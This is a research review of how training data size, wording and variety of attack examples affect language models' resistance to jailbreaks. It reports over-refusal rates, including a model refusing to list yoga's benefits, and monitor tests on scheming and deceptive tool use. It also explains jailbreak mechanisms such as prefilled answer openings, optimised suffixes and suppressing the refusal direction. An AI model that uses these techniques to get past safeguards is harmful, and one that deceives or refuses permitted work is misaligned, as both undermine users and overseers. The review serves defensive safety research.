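It isn't clear how training on more than about 6,400 pairs affects attack success. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained two of the models on 10,000 to 100,000 pairs, but for those runs they reported over-refusal and general ability, not attack success.

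### When a quarter of the jailbreaks is enough

In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found an even earlier plateau. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each word piece through only a few of them. Their method, RASA, finds the experts that successful jailbreaks activate unusually often and trains only those to refuse. It then adjusts the router so that a jailbroken request goes through mostly the same experts as the plain version.

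In most of the settings Liang and colleagues tested, 25–50% of the available jailbreak samples gave about the same protection as all of them, with no systematic rise in over-refusal. Results fluctuated more for attacks based on persuasion. They report these sizes as fractions, but the totals must have been small. They took their requests from AdvBench, a collection of 520, and kept 100 for testing. With one jailbroken version of each remaining request, each attack family could supply at most 420 samples, and a quarter of that is about 100.

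More samples may have made so little difference because of how RASA selects its training data. Before each of three rounds of training, it tests every pair again and drops those whose jailbroken version the model now refuses. If the model learns to refuse most of a family's attacks in the first round, much of the remaining data never enters training. The evaluation also leaves little room for improvement, since a model trained and tested on the same attack family gave harmless answers 100% of the time.

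Results are very different for attack families outside the training data. Liang and colleagues trained separate versions of two models, OLMoE and Qwen3, on each of three families: scrambled characters, nested stories and persuasion. The table shows the share of attacks that got a harmful answer.

| Model and training family | Scrambled characters | Nested stories | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, before training | 53% | 90% | 76% |
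| Scrambled characters | **0%** | 82% | 80% |
| Nested stories | 62% | **0%** | 84% |
| Persuasion | 61% | 42% | **0%** |
| Qwen3, before training | 96% | 96% | 91% |
| Scrambled characters | **0%** | 50% | 82% |
| Nested stories | 98% | **0%** | 81% |
| Persuasion | 100% | 94% | **0%** |

Of the 12 results for attack families outside the training data, six are better than before training and six are worse, although the paper describes consistent improvement on unseen attacks. Two of the improvements are large, and the other four are small.

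New harmful requests were much less of a problem than new disguises. Liang and colleagues also tested OLMoE on StrongREJECT, whose requests don't overlap with the training ones. The model gave harmless answers 96–100% of the time under the disguise used in training, but only 18–55% of the time under the other two. A few hundred requests were evidently enough to teach these models that a given disguise shouldn't change the answer, whatever the request, but a few hundred more with the same disguise would have taught them little about a different one.

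This makes the 25–50% finding less surprising, and less useful as a guide to how much data to collect in total. The finding suggests that a developer can stop collecting samples of any one attack family fairly soon, but not that covering only half of the families would be enough.

The training method also affects how far protection spreads. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned all of OLMoE's weights on scrambled-character attacks alone, the share of harmless answers rose to 100% for nested-story attacks and 98% for persuasion attacks. Those results alone would suggest that training on one attack family is enough, but the model also refused about 72% of the harmless requests in an over-refusal test, compared with 12% after RASA.

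### The results by type of test

The next table summarizes the experiments. Most entries show the attack success rate without the safety examples, then an arrow, then the rate with them.

| Safety training | Direct requests | Trained attack families | Unseen attack families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues, LLaMA 7B: 500–1,000 plain examples | Much lower average harmfulness | None in training | Not tested |
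| Yong and Bach, Llama 8B: 50 plain examples with reasoning | 81.7% → 8.1% | None in training | 87–94% → 14–25% |
| *WildTeaming at Scale*, Llama 2 7B: plain parts | 59.1% → 1.9% | None in training | 66.0% → 43.7% (templates); 71.0% → 57.5% (WildJailbreak) |
| *WildTeaming at Scale*, Llama 2 7B: 200,000 examples from all four parts | 59.1% → 3.1% | 71.0% → 1.7% | 66.0% → 14.0% (templates) |
| Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, four models: 2,153–6,410 preference pairs | Not reported separately | Not tested | 10–30% lower |
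| Liang and colleagues, OLMoE and Qwen3: one attack family, at most about 420 samples | Not reported | 53–96% → 0% | 53–96% → 42–100% |

Rates are low for direct requests and for attack families used in training in every row that reports them, whether the developers used 50 examples or 200,000. For unseen families, the final rates range from 14% to 100%, and the number of examples predicts them poorly.

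Improvement also levels off at very different dataset sizes. Bianchi and colleagues saw a large improvement by 500 to 1,000 examples, and Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues saw most of their improvement by 2,000. Yong and Bach's results barely changed between 50 and 1,000 examples, while the WildTeaming team needed up to 60,000 to reach its target. These numbers don't belong on a single graph.

### Why the sizes can't be pooled

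Plotting two of the results on WildJailbreak on a single graph would make it look as if more safety data made models less safe. Yong and Bach's Llama had an attack success rate of 24.6% after 50 plain examples, while the WildTeaming team's Llama 2 had a rate of 57.5% after tens of thousands.

The starting models explain at least part of this. The WildTeaming team began with a base model and removed refusals from its general training data, so WildJailbreak had to supply almost everything the model learned about refusing. Yong and Bach's examples probably revived earlier safety training, and each included a chain of reasoning for the model to imitate. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also used their 2,000 pairs on models that Meta and Alibaba had already trained for safety. *WildTeaming at Scale* points out that leading developers keep their safety data private even when they release a model's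 weights, so nobody outside those companies can work out the total number of safety examples used.

The papers also used five different judges. Yong and Bach had GPT-5 rate answers from 1 to 5 and counted anything above 1 as a success for the attacker, including a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that agreed with their human raters about 78% of the time, while the raters agreed with one another about 75% of the time. Liang and colleagues avoided that classifier because other researchers had reported that it misses many successful jailbreaks. They used GPT-4o-mini, and when they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check its verdicts, the share of answers judged harmless fell by four or five percentage points. That is larger than the difference in results between 50 and 1,000 examples in Yong and Bach's comparison, though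 it wouldn't matter much for a drop from 90% to zero.

Attack strength can matter more than either. After RASA training on all three families, OLMoE gave harmless answers to at least 98% of fixed single-message attacks. Against a group of AI agents that planned a conversation over several turns and adjusted to the replies, the rate with RASA was only 20%. A version of RASA adapted to conversations raised this to 45–55%.

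Finally, what counts as one example differs between papers. Bianchi and colleagues counted a request and a refusal, while Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues counted a request, a safe answer and the model's own mistake. Han and colleagues' consistency training had one of the smallest datasets, with 100 harmful prompts, and one of the best results, but the prompt count leaves out the fresh answers that the model trained on at every step.

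To produce a curve that developers could use for planning, researchers would need to keep the starting model, judge and set of attacks fixed and vary the numbers of harmful intents, attack families and variants separately. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues came closest by varying the number of pairs, topics and attack styles across four models. But their attack success results stop at about 6,400 pairs, when the smaller Qwen was still improving.

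## What a model learns from refusal examples

One explanation for these flat curves is that refusal training teaches a model very little new. Pretraining has already given it a rough sense of which requests are harmful and what a refusal looks like, so fine-tuning only has to connect the two through some simple cue. A few hundred examples are enough to do this, and more of the same kind add little. The model would still answer a harmful prompt that hides the cue.

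*SafeEvo* (2026) found that models already refused 15–48% of harmful requests after pretraining alone. Small groups of components containing under 1% of the model's weights accounted for these refusals, which almost vanished when the researchers disabled those components.

### Refusal in the opening words

A language model writes its answer one word piece at a time, and each piece depends on those before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that refusal training mostly changes the first few pieces. The chat version of Llama 2 7B began its answers to 96.1% of their 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

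Qi and colleagues then took the base version, which has had no refusal training, and gave it the opening of a refusal to continue. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions without the opening, and to 2.1% when the opening was "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. These models could already finish a refusal, so training only had to make them start one. Qi and colleagues also found that the probabilities chat and base models assigned to harmful answers differed far more over the first few word pieces than later on.

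The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is a product:

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\cdot\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1),$$

where $h_1$ is the first word piece and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Suppose training lowers the first factor from 0.7 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.95. The harmful answer becomes very unlikely, at about 0.1% instead of 66.5%. But an attacker who can fix the opening gets the harmful answer 95% of the time.

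Ordinary training data don't teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer, because people don't write examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Reinforcement learning rarely penalises harmful openings either, since a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this argument, in which training can change how a response opens without changing the base model's tendency to continue as it began.

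Some systems let users supply the start of the model's answer, which makes the weakness easy to test. Meta had trained its Llama 2 chat model to refuse harmful requests, but the model continued a harmful answer 42.1% of the time when given the first five word pieces and 57.0% of the time when given 40. Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 256 examples of a new kind, called "recovery examples", many of which contain a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then a refusal. The rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%. The success rates of other attacks also fell, from 65.6% to 19.0% for computer-optimised suffixes, which are strings added to the end of a request, and from 84.3% to 1.0% for unusual sampling settings.

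Other changes to training also affect later parts of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents the training data in stages. With this method, average suppression between the 20th and 100th word pieces of a harmful answer was 9.0 in log probability, compared with 3.3 for the baseline, which makes a typical piece about 300 times less likely than under the baseline. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the conversation before it answers, and the resulting changes spread across the assessment instead of concentrating at the start.

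### A signal that controls refusal

A language model represents each word piece as a list of thousands of numbers. A direction is a fixed pattern across that list that can be stronger or weaker. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that one direction largely controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Suppressing it made the models answer harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because, it said, yoga could be dangerous.

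Jailbreaks appear to act on the same signal. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, measured the signal under six attacks, from human-written templates to automated search. All six weakened it substantially, one by 83%. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea of a hidden cue.

Later, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found families of directions that control refusal, spanning up to five dimensions in every model tested. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including replies to incomplete requests and to requests beyond the model's abilities. The directions for these kinds were clearly different, with typical similarities of 0.4–0.6, where 1 means identical. Yet strengthening any of them had almost the same effect,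 raising refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Suppressing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30–50% for the kinds unrelated to safety.

In the four models that Coalson and Hong examined, suppressing one of several refusal directions was enough to make refusal collapse. They call such a system fail-open, because when part of it fails, the model answers instead of refusing.

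### Recognising harm and answering anyway

A model could comply with a harmful request because it missed the harm, or because it noticed the harm and answered anyway. *Minionese* (2026) describes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate internal signals for harmfulness and for refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the harmfulness signal remained. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal recognition of harm lasts throughout its answer. Yong and Bach's reasoning models fit this pattern, since they wrote that a request was harmful and then answered it.

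Further training can also break the connection by accident. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples. Attack success rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Inside one model, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended higher. Starting the answer with a stock refusal phrase halved attack success without retraining, and a few safety examples restored refusal.

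Yong and Bach's 50 safety examples probably repaired a connection of this kind. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes making such repairs without further training, by transferring the refusal direction from the original model into the fine-tuned model's weights. Deliberately harmful fine-tuning may do deeper damage. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that it displaces the internal structures behind refusal, so a handful of examples may not be enough to repair the damage.

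### Training without the usual signal

If refusal depends on one signal, a developer can weaken that signal during training and still require the model to refuse. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this with DeepRefusal, the method they present in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. At each training step, DeepRefusal suppresses the signal, called the refusal direction, at randomly chosen layers and positions, so the model has to learn to refuse using whatever remains. It also trains on recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues.

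The training set had 2,000 harmful requests, 4,000 ordinary conversations and 500 examples meant to limit over-refusal. Xie and colleagues used it to train four models with about 7 or 8 billion weights each, then tested them against human-written jailbreaks, requests disguised as computer code, optimised suffixes, prewritten openings to the model's answer and direct interference with the refusal signal. Two of their baselines used the same training set, so those comparisons isolate the effect of the method.

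Plain refusal training on these data did little to protect Llama 3 8B. The success rate of attacks disguised as code fell from 87.1% to 58.8%, but the success rate of attacks using optimised suffixes rose from 24.0% to 62.0%. The next table shows the results after Xie and colleagues added recovery examples and then varied the probability of suppression, with the data unchanged.

| Suppression probability | Attacks disguised as code | Optimised suffixes | Over-refusal |
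|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (recovery examples only) | 46.7% | 50.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 34.0% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 22.0% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Attacks that disguise requests as code stopped working, even though the training set contained none. The training also increased over-refusal, and beyond 0.5 over-refusal kept rising with almost no extra protection. The result doesn't hold for every model. On Mistral 7B, code attacks still succeeded 73.5% of the time after DeepRefusal, compared with 15.4% for CircuitBreaker, a rival method that disrupts harmful internal states.

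DeepRefusal suppresses a single direction that it fixes before training, while Coalson and Hong's fail-closed method builds several directions during training. It first finds a direction that controls refusal and trains the model to refuse with that direction suppressed. It then finds the new direction that controls refusal, trains the model with both suppressed, and continues this way for ten rounds. On harmless prompts, it suppresses nothing and keeps the model close to its original answers. Every round uses the same 5,000 harmful and 4,700 harmless prompts.

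Coalson and Hong tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters against six attacks: optimised suffixes, evolutionary search, an attacker model that revises its prompts, human-written templates, persuasion and altered word order. The table averages over all of them. Its last column gives the share of harmless prompts the models answered, weighting ordinary instructions and prompts that resemble harmful requests equally.

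| Added training | Attack success | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 95.4% |
| Recovery examples | 11.1% | 77.8% |
| Continuous adversarial training (altered input representations) | 4.5% | 70.5% |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 76.9% |
| Latent adversarial training (altered internal activity) | 2.1% | 77.6% |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.6% | 88.5% |

The fail-closed method leads latent adversarial training by 0.44 percentage points, just short of statistical significance. Its advantage on harmless prompts is larger, but its training set included 200 look-alikes from the same collection as the test. One model, Gemma 2 9B, accounts for most of the poor average for recovery examples. The fail-closed method was also weak on this model, where attacks that altered word order still worked 21.5% of the time.

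Coalson and Hong used published versions of the rival models where they could, so the rows also differ in training data. A better test is their own variant, which uses the same prompts but suppresses only the newest direction in each round. On Gemma 2 2B, attacks succeeded about five times as often against the variant as against the full method. On Llama 3 8B, suppressing all ten directions found in training raised the rate of harmful answers to 97% for the variant and 1% for the full method. The same examples had produced refusal that relied on one direction or on several, depending on what the model could use while it learned. However, the last five of the ten directions were barely active on real prompts, so describing the result as "ten pathways" would overstate it.

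### Why stock refusals don't last

The wording of the refusals matters as well. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, began from how repetitive refusals are. Half of Llama 3 8B's replies to harmful instructions opened with "I cannot provide information", while the commonest opening for ordinary instructions appeared about 1% of the time. They argue that such a refusal is an outlier, because it hardly depends on the request and is unlike the model's other text. They measure the unlikeness by perplexity,

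$$\mathrm{PPL}(r\mid x)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{|r|}\log p_0(r\mid x)\Big),$$

where $p_0$ is the original model and $|r|$ is the length of the reply $r$. A perplexity of 4 means that the model found each word piece about as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely ones.

Models memorised a stock refusal and an unrelated fixed sentence equally fast, within about 100 training steps. Both produced gradients seven to eight times as large as those from replies written for the particular request. This fits the idea that a stock refusal is an outlier, which models learn like any other fixed sentence.

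In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained base models on 1,000 harmful and 9,000 harmless instructions. The harmful ones came with either stock refusals or natural replies that explained what was wrong with the request. They then trained the models on 10,000 more harmless instructions. The table shows the share of harmful answers to direct requests.

| Base model | Stock refusals, at first | Stock refusals, after further training | Natural replies, at first | Natural replies, after further training |
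|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.3% | 74.8% | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9% | 86.5% | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35.1% | 60.6% |

Training on natural replies produced a safer model than training on stock refusals every time, but neither made refusal durable. The evidence that natural replies help a model keep refusing after further training is also weaker than it appears from the final figures. On Qwen, the refusal rate rose by 30 points with natural replies and by 26 with stock refusals, so the whole advantage existed before the further training. Only Llama clearly lost less with natural replies. After further training on school mathematics problems, its refusal rate fell from 67.7% to 34.2% with natural replies and from 60.6% to 16.2% with stock refusals.

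The natural replies were also longer and more varied, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated the effects of these properties. Perplexity correlated moderately with the loss of safety within each setting (0.49–0.67) but only weakly across all settings (0.28).

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, kept the number of safety examples at 256 and changed only the responses. When the responses were a stock refusal followed by a reason, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. When they gave only the reason, it answered 71%, and average jailbreak success went from 21% to 20%. Reasons that named the particular harm worked better than general warnings, and with them the model answered 80% of the harmless questions. Coalson and Hong found that refusals in the target model's own wording cut attack success by 46.8% relative to refusals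 from another model.

A safety example should therefore address the particular request, explain its specific harm, and use language that the model being trained would plausibly write. Recovery examples need more care. When Zhang and colleagues added them to the stock refusals used to train base models, the rate of harmful answers to direct requests rose from 41.9% to 77.4% on Llama and from 49.3% to 64.8% on Qwen, though it fell on Mistral. The same idea worked well for Qi and colleagues, possibly because they started from a model that already refused reliably.

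### How much the cue explains

The hypothesis explains well why some curves flatten early. Once a model has learned to refuse in response to a cue, another thousand plain requests mostly reinforce that link and don't help with prompts that lack the cue. The hypothesis also explains why changing the form of the examples, or what the model can rely on during training, can help when adding more of the same examples doesn't.

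The idea of one shared signal fits the results on attack families less well. If every jailbreak worked by weakening that signal, learning to resist one family should help against the rest, but Liang and colleagues found little transfer. Their models may have learned a separate cue for each disguise. Alternatively, some disguises, such as scrambled characters, may keep the model from detecting the harm at all, so strengthening the link from detection to refusal wouldn't help. This could explain Mistral's failure on requests disguised as code.

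A simple cue also doesn't explain why *WildTeaming at Scale* needed up to 60,000 examples to reach its target, or why the smaller Qwen in Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' study kept improving with every batch of pairs. Both results suggest that a model also has to learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which takes many more examples than learning to refuse. The most informative experiments on form kept the prompts fixed, so they don't show how few prompts a better method would need. DeepRefusal used 2,000 harmful requests and fail-closed alignment used 5,000, but either might have worked with 200.

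## Variety of attacks, and which ones are worth training on

A developer who collects attacks for training has to decide which ones to include as well as how many. Liang and colleagues found that training on a few hundred samples from one attack family protected a model against that family but did little against others. The evidence mostly supports using a varied collection, though a dataset that is varied in one respect can still be repetitive in another. Attacks also overlap, so the one that breaks a model most often may add little to a collection that already covers the same weakness.

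### Four kinds of variety

If the harmful request is again for a bakery's secret recipe, the four kinds look like this:

| What varies | Two different instances | Common measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Give me the recipe" and "I need the full list of ingredients" | Overlap between prompts |
| Harmful intent | The recipe and the code to the bakery's safe | Evenness across categories of harm |
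| Attack family | A scene from a play and an unusual encoding | Number of families, or the share of prompts using each |
| Unsafe response | A numbered recipe and a story with the recipe in it | Distance between answers in meaning |

Measures of wording only compare strings of words. Self-BLEU, for example, scores how much each prompt's short word sequences overlap with those in the rest of the dataset, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical prompts.

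For intent, researchers usually have a language model sort the prompts into categories and then compute the entropy,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of prompts in category $i$. The number $2^H$ is easier to read, because it is the number of equally common categories that would give the same entropy. A dataset spread evenly over 100 categories has $H=6.64$ and $2^H=100$. If half of its prompts fell into one category and the rest spread evenly over the other 99, $2^H$ would be only about 20.

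Attack families are harder to count, since the MLCommons taxonomy has 17 mechanisms and the WildTeaming team's has 5,688 clusters.

Researchers compare responses by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring the distance between the lists. The result can differ from a count of shared words, since two responses may have few phrases in common and still give the same instructions.

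### A dataset that varies wording, intent and attack method

Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) set out to vary the first three at once in *TRIDENT*. They started with 14 categories of harm and had a language model with its safety training removed write scenarios in each. The model then invented characters from the scenarios, added others connected to them, and wrote harmful requests in each character's voice. A crooked politician and a hacker, for example, want different things and ask for them in different words. Filtering out harmless requests and near-duplicates left 26,311 requests, and GPT-4o mini wrote a safe answer to each.

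A second dataset, TRIDENT-Edge, contains versions of the requests rewritten with six published jailbreak methods. One of the six versions of each request was picked at random and kept if it got past Llama 3.1 8B, which left 18,773 examples.

The characters spread the requests over more subjects. Sorted into 100 categories of intent, the first dataset had an entropy of 6.21, equivalent to about 74 equally common categories. Six existing datasets were equivalent to 34 to 47. The datasets differed much less in wording, with a Self-BLEU of 0.04 for the first dataset and 0.04 to 0.13 for the others.

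Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 examples from each source. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer got the highest of five possible harm scores. Averaged over seven tests, attack success fell from 38% to 7% after training on TRIDENT-Edge, and to 10% after training on the WildTeaming team's dataset, the best existing one. The WildTeaming data did slightly better on two tests, and one of the other five used prompts from TRIDENT-Edge.

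Varied wording alone didn't predict safety. Training on HH-RLHF, a collection of hand-written attacks that tied for the lowest overlap between prompts, left the model with an average attack success rate of 32%. Training on AART, the most repetitive dataset, left it with 12%. This may be because Wu and colleagues wrote new safe answers for AART's prompts but used HH-RLHF's existing ones.

Their ablations are more informative. In each one, they reduce one kind of variety and try to hold the others steady. The table gives average attack success over seven tests, but the tests differ between the two rows, so only comparisons within a row mean much.

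| Variety reduced | Before training | Less varied training sets | More varied set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 27% | 19% (simpler vocabulary); 19% (prompts that resemble one another) | 12% |
| Attack method | 37% | 24% (past-tense rewriting only); 20% (paraphrasing and restructuring only) | 10% |

The set with simpler vocabulary isolates the effect of wording better, because the rewriting was meant to keep each request's intent, whereas prompts that resemble one another probably also share subjects.

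For intent, the team compared a model trained on two of the 14 categories of harm with one trained on all of them. The narrowly trained model did somewhat better in its own two categories and worse in the others. One would expect this with a fixed number of examples, since each added category leaves fewer examples for the others.

The result for attack methods looks the strongest, but most of the gain came on attacks included in the training mixture. Attacks that disguise requests with invented personas, one of the six methods in the mixture, succeeded 9% of the time after mixed training and 49% after training on past-tense rewriting alone. On two collections of jailbreaks from other sources, attacks succeeded 20% and 19% of the time after mixed training, compared with 24–30% after training on a single method.

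Variety also can't be the whole explanation, because the mixture beat past-tense training even against past-tense rewriting, by 3% to 12%. For the mixture, the team kept only versions that got past Llama 3.1 8B, and they apparently didn't filter the single-method sets this way. The filter's effect is visible in their attacks on another model, Llama 3 8B. Each method alone succeeded on 27–42% of prompts, so a random mixture should have landed in that range, but TRIDENT-Edge succeeded on 81%. The varied training set therefore also had much stronger attacks, and the ablation doesn't show how much variety and strength each contributed.

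### Varied answers to the same prompt

*Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) keeps the prompts fixed and varies the answers. A model that usually refuses may still occasionally give an unsafe answer. If it does so 2% of the time, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in 64 independent tries is 73%. Such rare failures could be useful training data, but ordinary sampling is an inefficient way to find them because most samples repeat the same refusal.

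Their method begins 1,024 answers and writes only the first 64 word pieces of each. It keeps 256, extends them, keeps 64 of those and finishes them. At each cut it looks for the set $A$ that maximises

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{s\in A} q(s)\;+\;\lambda\,\bar d(A),$$

where $q(s)$ is the average probability that the model gives to the word pieces of answer $s$, $\bar d(A)$ is the average distance in meaning between pairs of answers, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Finding the best set exactly is too slow, so the method adds one answer at a time, which guarantees at least half of the best possible score. Nothing in this formula refers to harm. The method finds unsafe answers because refusals resemble one another, so a search for answers that differ soon leaves them behind.

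On average across 16 combinations of model and test set, at least one of the 64 varied answers was unsafe for 96% of prompts, compared with 70% for 64 ordinary samples. Finding the varied answers took 8–29% of the time needed to write all 1,024 answers in full.

Hajra and colleagues tested whether variety also helps in training. They collected unsafe answers in three ways and used each collection in reinforcement learning, with the unsafe answers as negative examples and refusals as positive ones. They then drew 64 ordinary samples for each test prompt and counted an attack as successful if any sample was unsafe.

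| Source of unsafe answers for training | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No further training | 0.75 |
| Diverse beam search (mostly varies individual words) | 0.41 |
| Ordinary sampling | 0.36 |
| Varied sampling | 0.24 |

The three sources rank in the same order by results as they do by variety. In an earlier comparison on one model, the average distance between unsafe answers was 0.24 for diverse beam search, 0.31 for ordinary sampling and 0.47 for the new method.

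The rates look high because a model has to be safe 64 times in a row to pass. If all prompts were equally risky, a rate of 0.75 would mean the model answers unsafely about 2.1% of the time, a rate of 0.36 about 0.7%, and a rate of 0.24 about 0.4%.

The experiment doesn't fully separate variety from quantity, though. Varied sampling finds failures on more prompts, and often more failures per prompt, so unless the team trained each model on the same number of failures, the model that did best also had more of them to learn from. The test also used repeated sampling, the same method that produced the training data, so it doesn't show whether the extra protection would hold against a new kind of disguise.

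### Monitors and unfamiliar failures

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test of variety on monitors, separate classifiers that read a conversation and flag it if it is unsafe. The basic training data left out seven kinds of failure: jailbreaks, two kinds of deception involving software tools, insecure code, scheming, extreme flattery and attempts to control the user. The researchers set each monitor to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations and measured its recall, the share of unsafe conversations it caught.

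Feng and colleagues then added some of the missing kinds to the training data and tested the monitors on a kind that was still missing. A gain in this test could come from variety or from a single added kind that resembles the one in the test. To tell these apart, they compared one monitor trained on all six extra kinds with six monitors trained on one extra kind each, counting a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. The table shows recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B.

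| Failure missing from training | No extra kinds | Any of six monitors, one extra kind each | One monitor, all six extra kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
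| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

Training on everything together helped a lot on scheming and hidden tool use, made almost no difference on most other categories, and hurt on jailbreaks. Joint training raised recall on scheming in all six models the team tested and lowered recall on jailbreaks in five of them. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone to catch failures they haven't foreseen.

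That conclusion seems right, but the comparison puts variety at a disadvantage. Each of the six monitors may raise false alarms on a different 1% of safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%, while the single monitor is limited to 1%. The last column is also higher than the first in every row, so adding other kinds of failure did help this model with each missing kind, though the most similar additions could often explain roughly all of the gain.

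### Why variety helps in some tests and not in others

The difference is most likely due to how far each test was from the training data. Wu and colleagues tested partly on the methods they had trained on, and their gains were smaller on outside jailbreaks. Hajra and colleagues used similar methods to find their training and test failures. Feng and colleagues removed whole kinds of failure from training, some of which have little in common. In the toy model with $K$ attack families, learning about some families helps with the others only if they share a feature that the learner can use. Scheming and hidden tool use both involve an assistant concealing what it is doing, which a monitor might learn as one feature, but insecure code doesn't look much like flattery.

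The tasks also differ, because a monitor has to detect unfamiliar failures, while a language model under attack may already detect the harm internally and only need a more reliable link between detection and refusal. Training on varied attacks could strengthen that link without teaching the model about any new kind of harm. This would make variety more useful in refusal training than in monitor training, but no one seems to have compared the two on the same attacks.

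Examples of unsafe responses need to be coherent and clearly unsafe as well as varied. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on unsafe responses generated by pushing a model's internal activity towards a fault such as toxicity. Pushing harder made the fault clearer but the responses less varied and less coherent. Only 41 of 136 settings gave better training data than prompting a model for unsafe responses. The paper also tested a score that combined clarity, coherence and variety, and was low whenever any of the three was low. This score predicted the classifiers' performance more consistently than clarity and coherence did alone.

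### How much safety each attack adds

Measures of variety don't show which attacks a developer should buy, write or generate next, because two attacks from different families may expose the same weakness. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore values attacks by their effect on the defence. For any set $S$ of attacks, let $v(S)$ be the safety score of a system after its developer has used those attacks to defend it. An attack's contribution is hard to measure because it depends on which others the developer already has.

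Their answer, AttackSHAP, applies the Shapley value, a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. With $n$ attacks in all, attack $i$ gets

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\,\not\ni\, i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the gain from adding attack $i$ to a set $S$ that lacks it. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the attacks in $S$ come before $i$. The score is therefore the average gain from adding attack $i$ when a developer adds all $n$ attacks one at a time in random order.

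Suppose a developer can train on three attacks: a play scene (A), a story within a story (B) and an unusual encoding (C). Training on each alone raises the safety score by 30, 24 and 18 points respectively. A covers everything B does, so adding B after A gains nothing, and adding A after B gains only 6 points. C exploits a separate weakness, so it adds 18 points regardless of which other attacks are included.

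| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 0 | 18 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 0 | 18 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 24 | 18 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 24 | 18 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 0 | 18 |
| C, B, A | 6 | 24 | 18 |
| Average | 18 | 12 | 18 |

The averages add up to 48 points, the gain from training on all three attacks. B has a lower Shapley value than C because A can replace it, even though B is more useful than C when each is used alone. A developer who can train on only two attacks would gain 30 points with A and B, or 48 with A and C.

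Picking the highest Shapley values may still not give the best set. If A and B were exact duplicates, worth 50 points alone or together, and C added 20, their Shapley values would be 25, 25 and 20. A developer who picked the two highest would get both duplicates and 50 points, while one duplicate and C would give 70.

### Successful attacks and useful attacks

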